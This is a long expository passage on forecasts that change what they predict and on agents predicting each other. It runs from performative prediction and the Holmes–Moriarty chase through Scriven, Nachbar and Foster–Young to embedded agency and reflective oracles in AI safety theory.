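With enough hermits, a forecast of an even split therefore comes true eventually, however few drivers believe it. Palacio-Vera concludes from this that a forecaster needs much less knowledge than Grunberg and Modigliani assumed. But the forecast comes true only because it has no date. If someone announces on Monday that the traffic will split evenly on Tuesday, the split may still be uneven on Tuesday and for some days afterwards, while Grunberg and Modigliani's correct prediction has to come true the first time. Palacio-Vera also admits that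 the equilibrium has to be unique, survive random disturbances, and not shift before people reach it, requirements he calls stringent.

His all-tracker case reverses the usual relation between public and private prediction. Suppose a forecaster knows that the share of a bank's depositors who keep their money there will be half of whatever share he announces. If he announces seven eighths, his public prediction is false, but his private prediction of seven sixteenths is correct.

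### Forecasts that reveal what the forecaster knows

So far, people have reacted only to the number in the forecast, but they can also ask what the forecaster must know to have published it. This helps explain Jordan's finding that a correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

An invented market, much simpler than Jordan's model, shows one way that more data can make correct prediction impossible. An army contract will go either to a town's bakers or to its brewers. Both trades burn coal and order it in advance. A trade that expects the contract orders 80 tonnes, and a trade that expects to lose it orders 40. The bakers know who will get the contract, but the brewers don't, so they order 60. The price of coal in shillings equals the total number of tonnes ordered.

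The town's forecaster also knows who will get the contract, and publishes a price before anyone orders. She has two options:

- She can publish different prices in the two cases. The brewers then learn from her forecast who has the contract, the two trades order 80 and 40 tonnes between them, and the price is 120 in both cases. At least one of her two forecasts is wrong.
- She can publish the same price in both cases. The brewers then learn nothing and order 60, so the price is 140 if the bakers get the contract and 100 if the brewers do. Her one forecast cannot be right in both cases.

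She cannot use what she knows about the contract to publish a correct prediction. If the two trades are equally likely to get the contract, a forecaster who knew nothing about it could publish 120 and be right on average.

The example depends on the two trades being exactly alike. If the brewers would order 90 tonnes with the contract instead of 80, the price would be 120 when the bakers win and 130 when the brewers win, and the forecaster could correctly publish either price. Economists have found a similar result for rational expectations, where people learn from market prices instead of a forecast. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), a review, gives an example with no equilibrium, then summarizes proofs that in smooth economies that meet some further conditions, equilibria in which prices reveal everything exist in all but exceptional cases.

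### Performative prediction

In machine learning, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast dates from 2020, when Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework called performative prediction. The forecaster publishes a predictor, a rule that makes a prediction about a person from known facts such as age and smoking history. People and institutions act on the predictions, so different predictors lead to different data.

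The framework distinguishes two ways in which a predictor can be good:

- A predictor is **performatively stable** if no rival has a smaller average error on the data that the predictor itself produces.
- A predictor is **performatively optimal** if its average error on the data it produces is no larger than any rival's average error on the data the rival would produce.

Suppose a bank predicts each borrower's chance of default and charges more for loans it considers risky, which causes more defaults. Let the actual chance of default be 20% plus half the predicted chance. If the bank predicts 40%, then 40% of borrowers default, so the prediction is stable. Its average squared error is 0.24, if a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the bank predicts 0%, only 20% of borrowers default, and the average squared error is 0.20. This prediction is optimal, meaning it has the lowest possible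 average squared error, although it is 20 percentage points too low. The error is smaller because borrowers are more likely to repay, which makes them easier to predict.

A bank that regularly refits its predictor to the latest data is doing what the pollster did when he published each result as the next poll. Mathematicians could prove that such methods reach a stable predictor only by assuming that outcomes respond smoothly enough to predictions. Perdomo points out that this assumption excludes many ordinary decisions. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities are below a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change what happens to a student.

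### Forecasting against an adversary

Perdomo's 2025 theorem does not require the smoothness condition. It applies where a prediction can change the outcome but not the facts the forecaster starts from. For example, a prediction of heart disease may lead a patient to give up smoking, but it cannot change how much he smoked before.

The theorem judges a predictor by a list of tests chosen in advance. Each test gives a weight *c*, between −1 and 1, to every combination of facts and forecast. The predictor passes if the average of

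*c* × (outcome − forecast)

is close to zero. If every weight is 1, the test checks only whether forecasts are right on average, which by Perdomo's account is what the 1954 authors asked for. If the weight is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the test checks whether forecasts are right on average among smokers. A test is continuous in the forecast if a small change in the forecast changes its weight only slightly.

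The proof begins with a game. In each round the forecaster commits to a forecast *p* between 0 and 1. An opponent sees it and picks any outcome *y* between 0 and 1.

To pass the test that weights everything by 1, the forecaster keeps a running total of her errors, each measured as outcome minus forecast. If the total is positive, her forecasts have been too low on average, so she forecasts 1. The outcome cannot be higher than 1, so the total cannot rise. If the total is negative, she forecasts 0, and it cannot fall. The total therefore stays within 1 of zero, even if the opponent makes every forecast wrong.

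With several tests she keeps a running total *E* for each one and proceeds as follows:

1. For every possible forecast *p*, she adds up *E* × *c*(*p*) over all the tests and calls the sum *S*(*p*).
2. If *S*(1) is positive or zero, she forecasts 1. If *S*(0) is negative or zero, she forecasts 0.
3. Otherwise *S* is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since the tests are continuous, *S* is zero somewhere in between, and she forecasts that number.
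4. In each case (*y* − *p*) × *S*(*p*) is at most zero, whatever outcome the opponent picks.

The last step limits how fast the totals can grow. One round changes the sum of the squared totals by

2(*y* − *p*)*S*(*p*) + (*y* − *p*)² × (the sum of the squared weights).

The first term is never positive, and the second is at most the number of tests, *k*. After *n* rounds the sum of squares is at most *kn*, so no total exceeds √(*kn*), and no test's average error exceeds √(*k*/*n*). Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published this algorithm in 2005, and Perdomo applied it to performative prediction twenty years later.

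Perdomo then replaces the opponent with real people who react to forecasts. The limit on the errors holds whatever outcomes occur, so it also holds for outcomes that the forecasts themselves have caused. After *n* rounds the forecaster has used *n* rules, one per round. Her final predictor picks one of these at random each time and uses its forecast. Its average error can differ from the recorded one only because the people she happened to meet were untypical. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error on every test is therefore at most

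√(*k*/*n*) + 4√((log *k* + log(1/*δ*))/*n*).

With four tests and *δ* = 0.05, this is about 0.10 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The error shrinks as one over the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many observations. No method can improve on that rate in general, because even the error in estimating how often a biased coin lands heads can't shrink faster.

The intermediate value theorem gives a zero of *S*, and also proves the one-price case of Grunberg and Modigliani's result. In their proof, the continuous function describes how people react, which the forecaster doesn't control, so its continuity has to be assumed. *S* is built from the tests, which can be chosen to make it continuous, so Perdomo needs to assume nothing about people's reactions except that outcomes are bounded.

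The theorem requires that people keep reacting to the same forecast in the same way. This is plausible for a hospital that assesses thousands of patients a year, but a pollster will never see 10,000 comparable elections. The theorem also does not cover the coal market, where the effect of a forecast of 120 depends on what the forecaster would have published in the other case. In Perdomo's setting, the outcome depends only on the known facts and the number announced.

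### The election with a jump

In the election for which no poll is correct, the candidate gets 55% of the vote after a poll of 50% or less and 45% after any higher poll. If the pollster tosses a coin in each of many such elections to choose between publishing 50% and 50.01%, his average forecast is 50.005% and the average vote is 50%, so he is almost exactly right on average.

For any test with weight *c*(*P*), his average error is

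½ × *c*(50) × 5 − ½ × *c*(50.01) × 5.01.

If the test is continuous, *c*(50) and *c*(50.01) are nearly equal, so the two terms nearly cancel. If they don't cancel well enough, the pollster can replace 50.01 with a number closer to 50, such as 50.001. He can pass any continuous test to any accuracy this way, but he has to know the test first, because for every pair of forecasts some continuous test is steep enough to distinguish them.

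Checking each exact forecast shows that it fails. When the forecaster published 50, the vote was always 55, and when he published 50.01, it was always 45. A test that gives weight 1 to a forecast of exactly 50 and 0 to every other forecast has an average error of 2.5 points, and moving the forecasts closer together does not reduce it.

Voters care about such a test because they want to know who will win. The pollster announces a narrow lead before every defeat and a tie before every victory. Randomizing makes his errors cancel over many elections, but in any one election he is certain to be wrong by about five points. Morgenstern's claim therefore still holds for this election if the pollster has to be right on the day.

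### Passing the tests and explaining nothing

A predictor that passes enough tests is also performatively stable. Let *p* be its forecast, *h* a rival's forecast and *y* the outcome. Then

(*y* − *h*)² − (*y* − *p*)² = (*p* − *h*)² + 2(*y* − *p*)(*p* − *h*).

If the predictor passes the tests that use *p* and *h* as weights, the last term is close to zero on average. The first term on the right is never negative, so the rival cannot do noticeably better on the same data. Perdomo proves a version of this for binary outcomes. A forecaster who looks only at her own data will therefore find no reason to change her predictor.

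But the rival would have produced different data, and Perdomo shows how much this can matter. In his example, nothing is known about the individuals, and there is only a forecast of the probability that something happens. If the forecast is 50% or less, the actual probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the actual probability is one point lower. A school whose students' chances of graduating responded to its forecasts in this way could pass any continuous test by alternating between 50% and a figure just above it. Even someone who checked each exact forecast would find it off by only about one point.

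About half the students graduate, but all of them have practically the same forecast. The average squared error is about 0.25, which is also the variance of the outcomes, so the predictor explains none of the variation. Perdomo proves that no fixed forecast has a larger error, apart from a difference that vanishes as the two alternating figures approach each other. If the school forecast 0% for everyone, 1% would graduate, and if it forecast 100% for everyone, 99% would graduate. The error would be 0.01 in either case.

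The optimal predictor is 25 times as accurate as the one that passes the tests, but by this measure of accuracy, a school where almost everyone fails is as good as one where almost everyone graduates. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can instead use a measure that rewards the outcome she wants. Here, that would mean forecasting 100% for everyone.

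## Proofs that an opponent cannot always be predicted

Perdomo's forecaster stays right on average even against an opponent who reads each forecast and makes it false. Being right on average would not help Moriarty, who has to be at the right station on one particular day. In some proofs about his harder task, each player knows exactly how the other decides, and the question is whether anyone can calculate the best reply. In others, the players see only each other's past moves, and the question is whether they can learn to predict the next one.

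### Two programs that run each other

Suppose Holmes and Moriarty each leave the choice of station to a computer program, and each program receives the full text of the other. Moriarty's program is written to run Holmes's and pick the same station. Holmes's program is written to run Moriarty's and pick the other station. When Moriarty's program runs Holmes's, Holmes's starts by running Moriarty's, which starts by running Holmes's again, and so on without end. Neither program ever picks a station, however fast the computers are.

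Here Morgenstern's endless chain does stop Holmes and Moriarty from acting, because each man's program runs the other's, not because their interests are opposed. Holmes and Watson want to meet, but if each man's program runs the other's and chooses the same destination, neither program finishes. If Watson's program instead picks Canterbury without running Holmes's, Holmes's program finishes at once and predicts correctly.

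A program can also stop partway along the chain. Suppose Moriarty's program follows it for ten steps and then chooses Dover. A Holmes program with time for eleven steps will predict this and get away, but one with time for only nine will have to guess.

### Scriven's contrary person

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), started from published forecasts that defeat themselves and noted that a forecast can do this without being published. In his example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his record. The agent announces no forecast, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident and may drive more carefully as a result.

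Scriven then imagined a man who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, and called him "contrapredictive". A man is contrapredictive exactly when surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the difference in value between his best and worst options. For example, a man who values tea at 10, coffee at 6 and surprise at 5 is contrapredictive, because he prefers unpredicted coffee, worth 11, to predicted tea, worth 10.

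The proof also requires that the man know all the information the predictor has about him and be able to work out what follows from it before he has to choose. Suppose the information implies that he will choose tea. He works this out and chooses coffee, so the information implied something false. True information therefore yields no prediction. Reversing the prediction to coffee to allow for his contrariness doesn't help, because he can follow the same reasoning and choose tea.

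Tossing a coin would also frustrate the predictor, but Scriven's claim is stronger. If a man picks at random among *n* options, the predictor has a 1 in *n* chance of being right. If the man can repeat the predictor's calculation, the predictor has no chance of being right unless he guesses instead of calculating.

Scriven proposed a demonstration that people can be contrary in this way. Someone guesses aloud whether a man will turn his head left or right, and the man does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024. The demonstration is convincing for predictions the man hears, but it doesn't show that he could work out a prediction nobody tells him.

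Scriven did not conclude that human choices have no causes. A programmer could easily make a computer defy predictions, and afterwards anyone could explain exactly why it chose as it did. Scriven also noted that a third person who sees that the predictor expects tea can predict coffee, since a man with only those two options cannot prove both predictions wrong. Rummens and Cuypers later distinguished more generally between predictors who are part of the universe they predict and an observer outside it. Morgenstern's silent stationmaster comes close to being such an observer.

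Scriven thought that a single rich contrary voter could also spoil Simon's election forecast by repeating the poll or bribing the pollster, and so working out the published figure in advance. But unless the voter also buys other people's votes, he can change the result by only one vote.

### Lewis and Richardson's reply

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. If the predictor lacks the time or computing power to finish his calculation, his failure shows only that he was a poor predictor. The contrary man, whom they called the avoider, must also have enough of both to finish, or he cannot know what to falsify. Scriven assumed that each could finish when facing the other. Lewis and Richardson named this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

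The time each man needs to calculate depends on how long the other calculates. Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need an hour more than the other uses. If the avoider calculates for ten hours, the predictor needs eleven, but then the avoider needs twelve, so no pair of times is enough for both. If instead each needed one hour plus half the other's time, two hours each would be enough.

The second case cannot describe a predictor and an avoider who both reason perfectly, because by Scriven's own proof, a correct calculation would then produce a false prediction. The first case fits much better, since predicting someone's conclusion by retracing his steps takes at least as many steps as he took. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns what to avoid and the prediction comes true, whereas if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

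Scriven's conclusion was plausible partly because of an ambiguity. Against any given avoider, some predictor can calculate enough to finish, and against any given predictor, some avoider can. It is easy to mistake these two claims for the claim that both can finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider he cannot predict, but they reject the claim that a single avoider could escape every predictor.

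Scriven could answer that the avoider has no deadline and postpones his choice until he has finished calculating. Such an avoider would escape every predictor with limited time. But the predictor can then have unlimited time too, in which case neither man ever stops calculating. Lewis and Richardson refused to count endless calculation as possible even in principle, and an avoider who never chooses leaves nothing to predict.

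This reply succeeds against the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, because people have deadlines. Holmes has to decide by the time the train leaves Canterbury, so a Moriarty who could calculate enough before then would catch him. But Holmes and Moriarty cannot both have this advantage over each other, so premise 1 of Morgenstern's argument fails for at least one of them.

### No program is a best reply to every program

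In *Modeling Rational Players*, published in two parts in 1987 and 1988, the British economist Ken Binmore treated rational players as computing machines. Each player is a program that reads a description of the opponent's program and picks an action. Treating players as programs removes the deadline, since a program may take any finite time. Koppl and Rosser followed Binmore in their 2002 article on the train chase. Their proof uses a best reply with no fixed point and a program that is given its own number as the description of its opponent.

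A program is a finite text, so one can number all programs. Suppose that each traveller's program receives the number of the other traveller's program, and that program *r* always finishes and gives Holmes a best reply to every opponent.

1. Holmes's best reply to a station is the other station. This function has no fixed point, since no station is its own opposite.
2. Moriarty may also be using program *r*. Both men's programs then receive the number *r*.
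3. The same program with the same input gives the same answer, so both men get off at the same station.
4. Holmes's best reply was the other station. Program *r* has therefore failed, which contradicts the assumption.

Moriarty wants to be where Holmes is, so a copy of his own program does not defeat him. He loses to a Holmes program that runs Moriarty's program with its own number as input, finds out where Moriarty will go, and picks the other station. This program needs to know its own number, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Since Moriarty's program always finishes, so does this one, and Holmes always escapes.

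For each Holmes program that always finishes, there is a Moriarty program that runs it and catches him every time. The proof shows that every program fails against some opponent, though which opponent depends on the program. It doesn't show that any program fails against every opponent, or that any opponent is unpredictable to everyone.

The requirement that programs finish matters because, without it, Moriarty can have a program that is a best reply to every program Holmes could use. Moriarty's program runs Holmes's until it finishes and then picks the same station. If Holmes's program never finishes, neither does Moriarty's. Suppose that a traveller who is still undecided when the train stops at Canterbury stays in his seat. Both men then end up at Dover, and Moriarty wins. An ordinary description of a game doesn't specify what happens to a player who never decides, but here that rule determines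 the outcome.

Randomizing does not remove the difficulty, as the economist John Nachbar notes in a 1996 version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. Suppose Anna's program reads Ben's and chooses a probability of showing heads. Ben's program can calculate that probability, then show tails if it is one half or more and heads if it is less. Anna should then have shown the same side as Ben for certain, so her program is never a best reply to his. If she shows heads with a probability of exactly one half, she loses nothing on average, as with the 1944 odds, but she misses the chance to win a penny every time.

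### Restricting the opponents

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that rational play is possible if the players face only certain games and only rational opponents. Each player's program is then a best reply to the other's, so the result is an equilibrium. Many such restrictions work, but no single program is rational under all of them.

Suppose Holmes and Watson want to meet at one of two equally good stations. In one group of travellers, everyone's program picks the earlier station, and in another group, everyone's program picks the later one. Any two travellers from the same group meet, and each has made his best reply. If Holmes comes from the first group and Watson from the second, they miss each other, though neither program has a flaw that one could find without looking at the other. As Nachbar puts it, Canning's restrictions build in a rule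 for choosing among equilibria. Rational play becomes possible because the players share this rule, which doesn't follow from rationality alone.

Canning's result is of little use to Holmes and Moriarty, whose game has no equilibrium in definite choices and so offers no rule to agree on. The reply also concerns programs that know each other's texts. Anderlini and others have studied similar limits on machine players, and two later results show how delicate exact best replies can be:

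- Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, studied games that the same players repeat without end. If a machine with a fixed amount of memory can follow a strategy, some machine of the same kind can follow a best reply to it, though it may take a more powerful computer to find that reply. Letting the players be computers with unlimited memory doesn't close the gap, because some strategies that such a computer can follow have no best reply that one can follow.
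- Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, found that best replies may not be computable even when the game's equilibria are. Approximate equilibria and replies that allow for error are computable.

A program that compares the values of two choices by calculating them to more and more decimal places will eventually detect any difference. If the values are exactly equal, it can never confirm this, because the next decimal place might still separate them.

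### Learning with a grain of truth

People can seldom read each other's programs, but they can watch each other play. Suppose Anna and Ben play their coin game every day forever. A strategy is now a rule that gives a player's next move, or the odds of each move, after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a belief, which assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies, and updates it by Bayes's rule as the game goes on.

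Suppose Anna believes that Ben almost certainly tosses his coin, but gives a 1% chance to his always showing heads. If he does always show heads, that 1% will rise to about 91% after ten days, because ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely from a Ben who always shows heads as from a Ben who tosses. Had she started with 0%, no number of heads would have changed her mind.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players learn to predict each other with probability one if each player's initial belief contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. The players learn the probabilities of each other's actions, but not the outcome of each random choice. If each also makes his best reply to his belief, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

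This would answer Hayek's question of how people come to have correct expectations, if players could be relied on to start with a grain of truth. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed how hard that condition is to meet. No belief can prepare Anna for every strategy. Whatever method she uses to forecast Ben's next move, he could have a strategy of showing heads whenever she gives heads a chance of one half or less, and tails otherwise. Her forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points every day. She therefore has to hope that Ben uses one of the strategies she can learn to predict.

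Nachbar's simplest example allows three strategies: tossing the coin, always showing heads and always showing tails. Each player gives all three some probability, so each can learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best reply to such a belief. Anna does best to watch what Ben shows on the first day and show the same from then on, while Ben does best to watch Anna and show the opposite. So both use strategies that the other has ruled out.

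Suppose both show heads on the first day. On the second day Anna shows heads again, expecting Ben to repeat himself, and Ben shows tails, expecting Anna to repeat herself. Ben has now shown both heads and tails, so Anna concludes that he must be tossing his coin. Against a coin tosser it doesn't matter what she shows, so she may as well keep showing heads. Ben keeps showing tails and takes a penny from her every day. Although she follows Bayes's rule perfectly, she goes on believing that the next coin is equally likely to be heads or tails.

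Allowing more strategies doesn't solve the problem. If the players also consider strategies that copy or reverse the first day's move, the best reply becomes more complicated and again falls outside the list. Nachbar proved that this happens in the coin game for every list that meets some modest conditions, however patient the players are. The main condition is that each player's list includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and that both lists follow the same principles.

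The argument is short if Anna uses a strategy that never randomizes. For any such strategy, Ben could have one that always shows the opposite of what hers prescribes, so that she loses every day. She could have broken even by tossing her coin. If her strategy is nevertheless a best reply to her belief, she must be so sure Ben isn't using this strategy that she would never learn to predict him if he were. But his strategy is hers with heads and tails swapped, so it belongs on the list of strategies she was supposed to be able to predict.

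Nachbar claimed only that caution and rationality do not rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. The difficulty is reaching an equilibrium without assuming from the start that the players' beliefs fit together. He compared his conditions on lists with Binmore's demand for a program that is rational against every opponent, and Canning's restrictions with lists that violate those conditions. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extended the theorem to a wider class of conditions on beliefs. AI safety researchers later proposed getting around the problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that programs can ask about one another.

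One objection to the theorem is that real beliefs need not be so even-handed. Two people from the same town may both think that some strategies are natural and others absurd, as Holmes and Watson do if they have always met at Canterbury. Such a shared habit works like one of Canning's restrictions. Nachbar's conditions exclude it because it amounts to a good deal of agreement before play begins.

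### Foster and Young's theorem

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that puts no conditions on the players' beliefs, on how they learn from past play, or on how far ahead they look. It does assume that neither player knows exactly what the other wants.

In their example, Anna and Ben play the coin game once a day for prizes. If both show heads, Ben buys Anna an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If she shows heads and he shows tails, she buys him a coke, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Tastes don't change from day to day, and each player knows only their own.

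In the formal version, a win is worth about 1 to a player and a loss about −1. Before the first day, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, anywhere between −λ/2 and λ/2. Each player sees only their own payoffs, though both know how chance drew them. Suppose Anna's payoffs come out like this:

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows heads | 1.03 | −0.98 |
| Anna shows tails | −1.01 | 1.00 |

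If she thinks Ben will show heads with probability *p*, she is indifferent between her two choices only when

1.03*p* − 0.98(1 − *p*) = −1.01*p* + 1.00(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.4925. If her forecast is even slightly higher, a perfectly rational Anna shows heads for certain, and if it is slightly lower, she shows tails for certain.

Her forecast will almost surely miss that exact number. It depends on her initial belief and on what has happened so far, but it cannot depend on her own payoffs, because Ben doesn't know them and she can learn nothing about him from them. After ten days there are about a million possible histories, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts. Her payoffs could have been any of infinitely many numbers, and the chance that they fit one of those forecasts exactly is zero. The same is true on every other day, and for Ben.

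So if both players think only of today's prize, neither ever tosses a coin to decide. Suppose Ben has alternated tails and heads for ten days, and Anna expects tails on the eleventh. She shows tails. If Ben predicts well, he anticipates this and shows heads, which makes her forecast false. However the players reason, each shows a definite side, and one of them loses. With Anna's payoffs above, if she loses with heads, she had given Ben's heads a chance of at least 49% when he was certain to show tails. Every day at least one player makes a mistake of about this size.

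James Jordan had used the same argument in 1993 to show that players who consider only the current round cannot learn a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future, and who can test each other and look for complicated patterns.

By their definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between the probabilities the player forecasts and those the opponent actually uses goes to zero over time. A player can therefore keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. For example, a player who is badly wrong only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 100 bad mistakes in the first 10,000 days and still counts as learning to predict.

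The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, such as the coin game, in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability. The payoffs include small random changes. If these changes are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play comes close to equilibrium only occasionally, if at all. This holds however patient the players are, as long as they value the distant future less than the present.

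The proof supposes that both players do learn to predict and derives something that has probability zero:

1. If mistakes become rare, there must be a long run of days on which both players' forecasts are nearly right.
2. By tossing a fair coin every day, each player can be sure of getting at least about zero on average. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss and their forecasts nearly agree with the facts, so neither can expect much more than zero.
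3. If Anna were nearly certain to show heads on one of these days, Ben would foresee it and could win almost a whole prize that day, then toss his coin ever after. He would expect clearly more than zero, which step 2 has ruled out. The same holds for Anna, so both must randomize on every day of the run.
4. A rational player randomizes only if indifferent. Anna must therefore be indifferent between showing heads throughout the run and showing tails throughout it, with the best possible play afterwards in either case.
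5. Raise both of her payoffs from heads by the same amount. If the run is long enough, the advantage of heads strictly rises. At most one value of that increase can make her indifferent, and the chance of drawing exactly that value is zero.

When players care only about the current period, at least one of them makes a badly wrong prediction every period. The theorem shows that such mistakes never become rare among patient players either, and Foster and Young describe them as happening in almost every period.

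The theorem applies even when players have rational expectations, meaning that each correctly works out what past play reveals about the opponent's probable tastes. Their beliefs come to match an equilibrium, but these beliefs describe the average of all the opponents Anna might have faced. They are badly wrong about almost every individual Ben. Muth needed farmers to be right only on average, but Anna has to predict the one opponent she is playing.

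An outside observer may not see this problem. If Anna and Ben each expect the other to show heads as often as in the past, and choose the best reply to that, the long-run frequencies in the ordinary coin game approach one half, as in equilibrium. But neither player is randomizing, and an observer may find patterns in their play that they don't notice themselves.

The impossibility depends heavily on perfect rationality. Suppose Ben tosses a fair coin. With the payoffs above, Anna gets 0.025 on average from heads and −0.005 from tails, so if she tosses a coin too, she gets 0.015 of a prize a day less than if she always chose heads. If both players were willing to lose that much, each could toss a coin and forecast the other's odds perfectly, but Foster and Young's players will not accept any loss.

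It also matters that the players' tastes are drawn at random only once. Harsanyi's players never randomize either, but their tastes change from day to day, so each can correctly forecast the probabilities of the other's actions.

For games in general, Foster and Young's result is weaker. If chance adds normally distributed amounts to the payoffs of any finite game, there is some probability that a player never learns to predict, since the changes might turn the game into something like the coin game. That probability may be tiny, and the result gives little reason to expect failure in a game like Holmes and Watson's, where both players want to meet.

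The assumptions behind these results differ as follows.

| Result | Time | Knowledge of payoffs | Randomization | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scriven | Avoider can repeat the predictor's calculation before his deadline | Both may know that the avoider wants to falsify predictions | Not needed | True information yields no prediction of the avoider |
| Lewis and Richardson | Each needs more calculation the more the other does | As for Scriven | Set aside | Predictor and avoider cannot both finish |
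| Koppl and Rosser, after Binmore | Any finite time, but every program must finish | Both know the payoffs and each other's programs | None in the proof above, though allowing it does not help | Every program fails against some opponent |
| Canning | Programs must finish | Both know the payoffs and each other's programs | Not needed in games with an equilibrium in definite choices | Rational play is possible among suitable opponents |
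| Kalai and Lehrer | Endless repetition | Each needs to know only their own | Allowed | Players with a grain of truth learn to predict |
| Nachbar | Endless repetition | Both know all payoffs | Allowed, alongside definite strategies | Even-handed beliefs cannot guarantee both prediction and best replies |
| Foster and Young | Endless repetition, with any degree of patience | Each knows only their own | Allowed, but rational only when exactly indifferent | Someone almost surely never learns to predict |

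## Agents that predict each other in AI safety theory

Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other even with unlimited time to think. AI safety researchers had the same problem when they tried to describe a machine that reasons well in a world containing other machines as capable as itself. The fullest statement of the problem is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the theory behind safe AI.

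### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He is outside the game and affects it only by pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is an ideal agent that considers every environment a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI.

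Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her head is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. If the world also contains agents as capable as she is, a complete model would have to include their models of her.

Bayesian learning loses many of its guarantees if the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Game theorists' "grain of truth" condition requires the same thing of a player's beliefs about opponents, that the truth be among the hypotheses. Suppose Emmy watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, initially equally likely: that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies her odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are ten ahead, she is about 98% sure of the 60% hypothesis, and whenever tails are ten ahead, she is about 98% sure of the 40% hypothesis. With a fair coin, both will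 keep happening, so her beliefs never settle.

When other agents react to Emmy's beliefs, the requirement can even be contradictory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be accurate. They also mention rock-paper-scissors between players who want to win and can predict each other better than chance. The first example is the same problem as Morgenstern's published forecast, and the second is the same as his train chase.

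Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems using ideas of belief and choice that fit Alexei but not Emmy. They don't claim that a future AI system will cause a disaster because it cannot solve such puzzles. They present the work mainly as an intellectual puzzle, which seems right, since it doesn't show that a practical system needs the answer.

### Holmes and Moriarty consult an oracle

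In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Oracles of the usual kind form a hierarchy. An oracle that can determine whether any ordinary program will stop cannot do the same for programs that use that oracle. A stronger oracle can, but it fails for programs that use it, and so on.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined a device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. Every question has the form "Is the chance that this program returns 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle must follow these rules:

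- If the chance is greater than *p*, the answer is yes.
- If the chance is less than *p*, the answer is no.
- If the chance is exactly *p*, the answer may be yes or no at random, with any odds.

The oracle draws each random answer afresh, so a program cannot find out what another program will hear by asking the same question.

The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program, like Scriven's contrary man, does the opposite of what is predicted. It queries the oracle on whether it is itself more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle were certain to answer yes, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle were certain to answer no, the program would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. The only consistent possibility is that the oracle answers yes exactly half the time,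 so the program returns 1 exactly half the time.

With the 1944 payoffs, Holmes does better at Canterbury if Moriarty's chance of going to Dover is above 0.6, and at Dover if it is below. Moriarty does better at Dover if Holmes's chance of going there is above 0.4, and at Canterbury if it is below. Each man's program queries the oracle on whether the other's chance of going to Dover is above the relevant threshold, and acts on the answer.

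1. Suppose Moriarty's chance of going to Dover is above 0.6. The oracle must answer yes to Holmes, who gets off at Canterbury for certain. Since Holmes now has no chance of going to Dover, the oracle must answer no to Moriarty, who also stops at Canterbury for certain. His chance of going to Dover is therefore 0, which contradicts the assumption.
2. Suppose it is below 0.6. The oracle must answer no to Holmes, who stays on to Dover for certain. It must then answer yes to Moriarty, who goes to Dover for certain. His chance of going there is 1, which is another contradiction.
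3. So Moriarty's chance of going to Dover is exactly 0.6, which means that the oracle answers yes to him 60% of the time. It may answer him at random only if Holmes's chance of going to Dover is exactly 0.4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern calculated the same odds. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that if each player's program chooses between two actions in this way, the oracle's answers are consistent exactly when the players' odds form a Nash equilibrium.

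Holmes's program does not need to be given the number 0.6. Rescale his payoffs so that death is worth 0, safety in England 2/3 and the Continent 1. Fallenstein and colleagues' recipe uses a small test program that samples Moriarty's choice and then returns 1 with probability

(value of Canterbury − value of Dover + 1) / 2.

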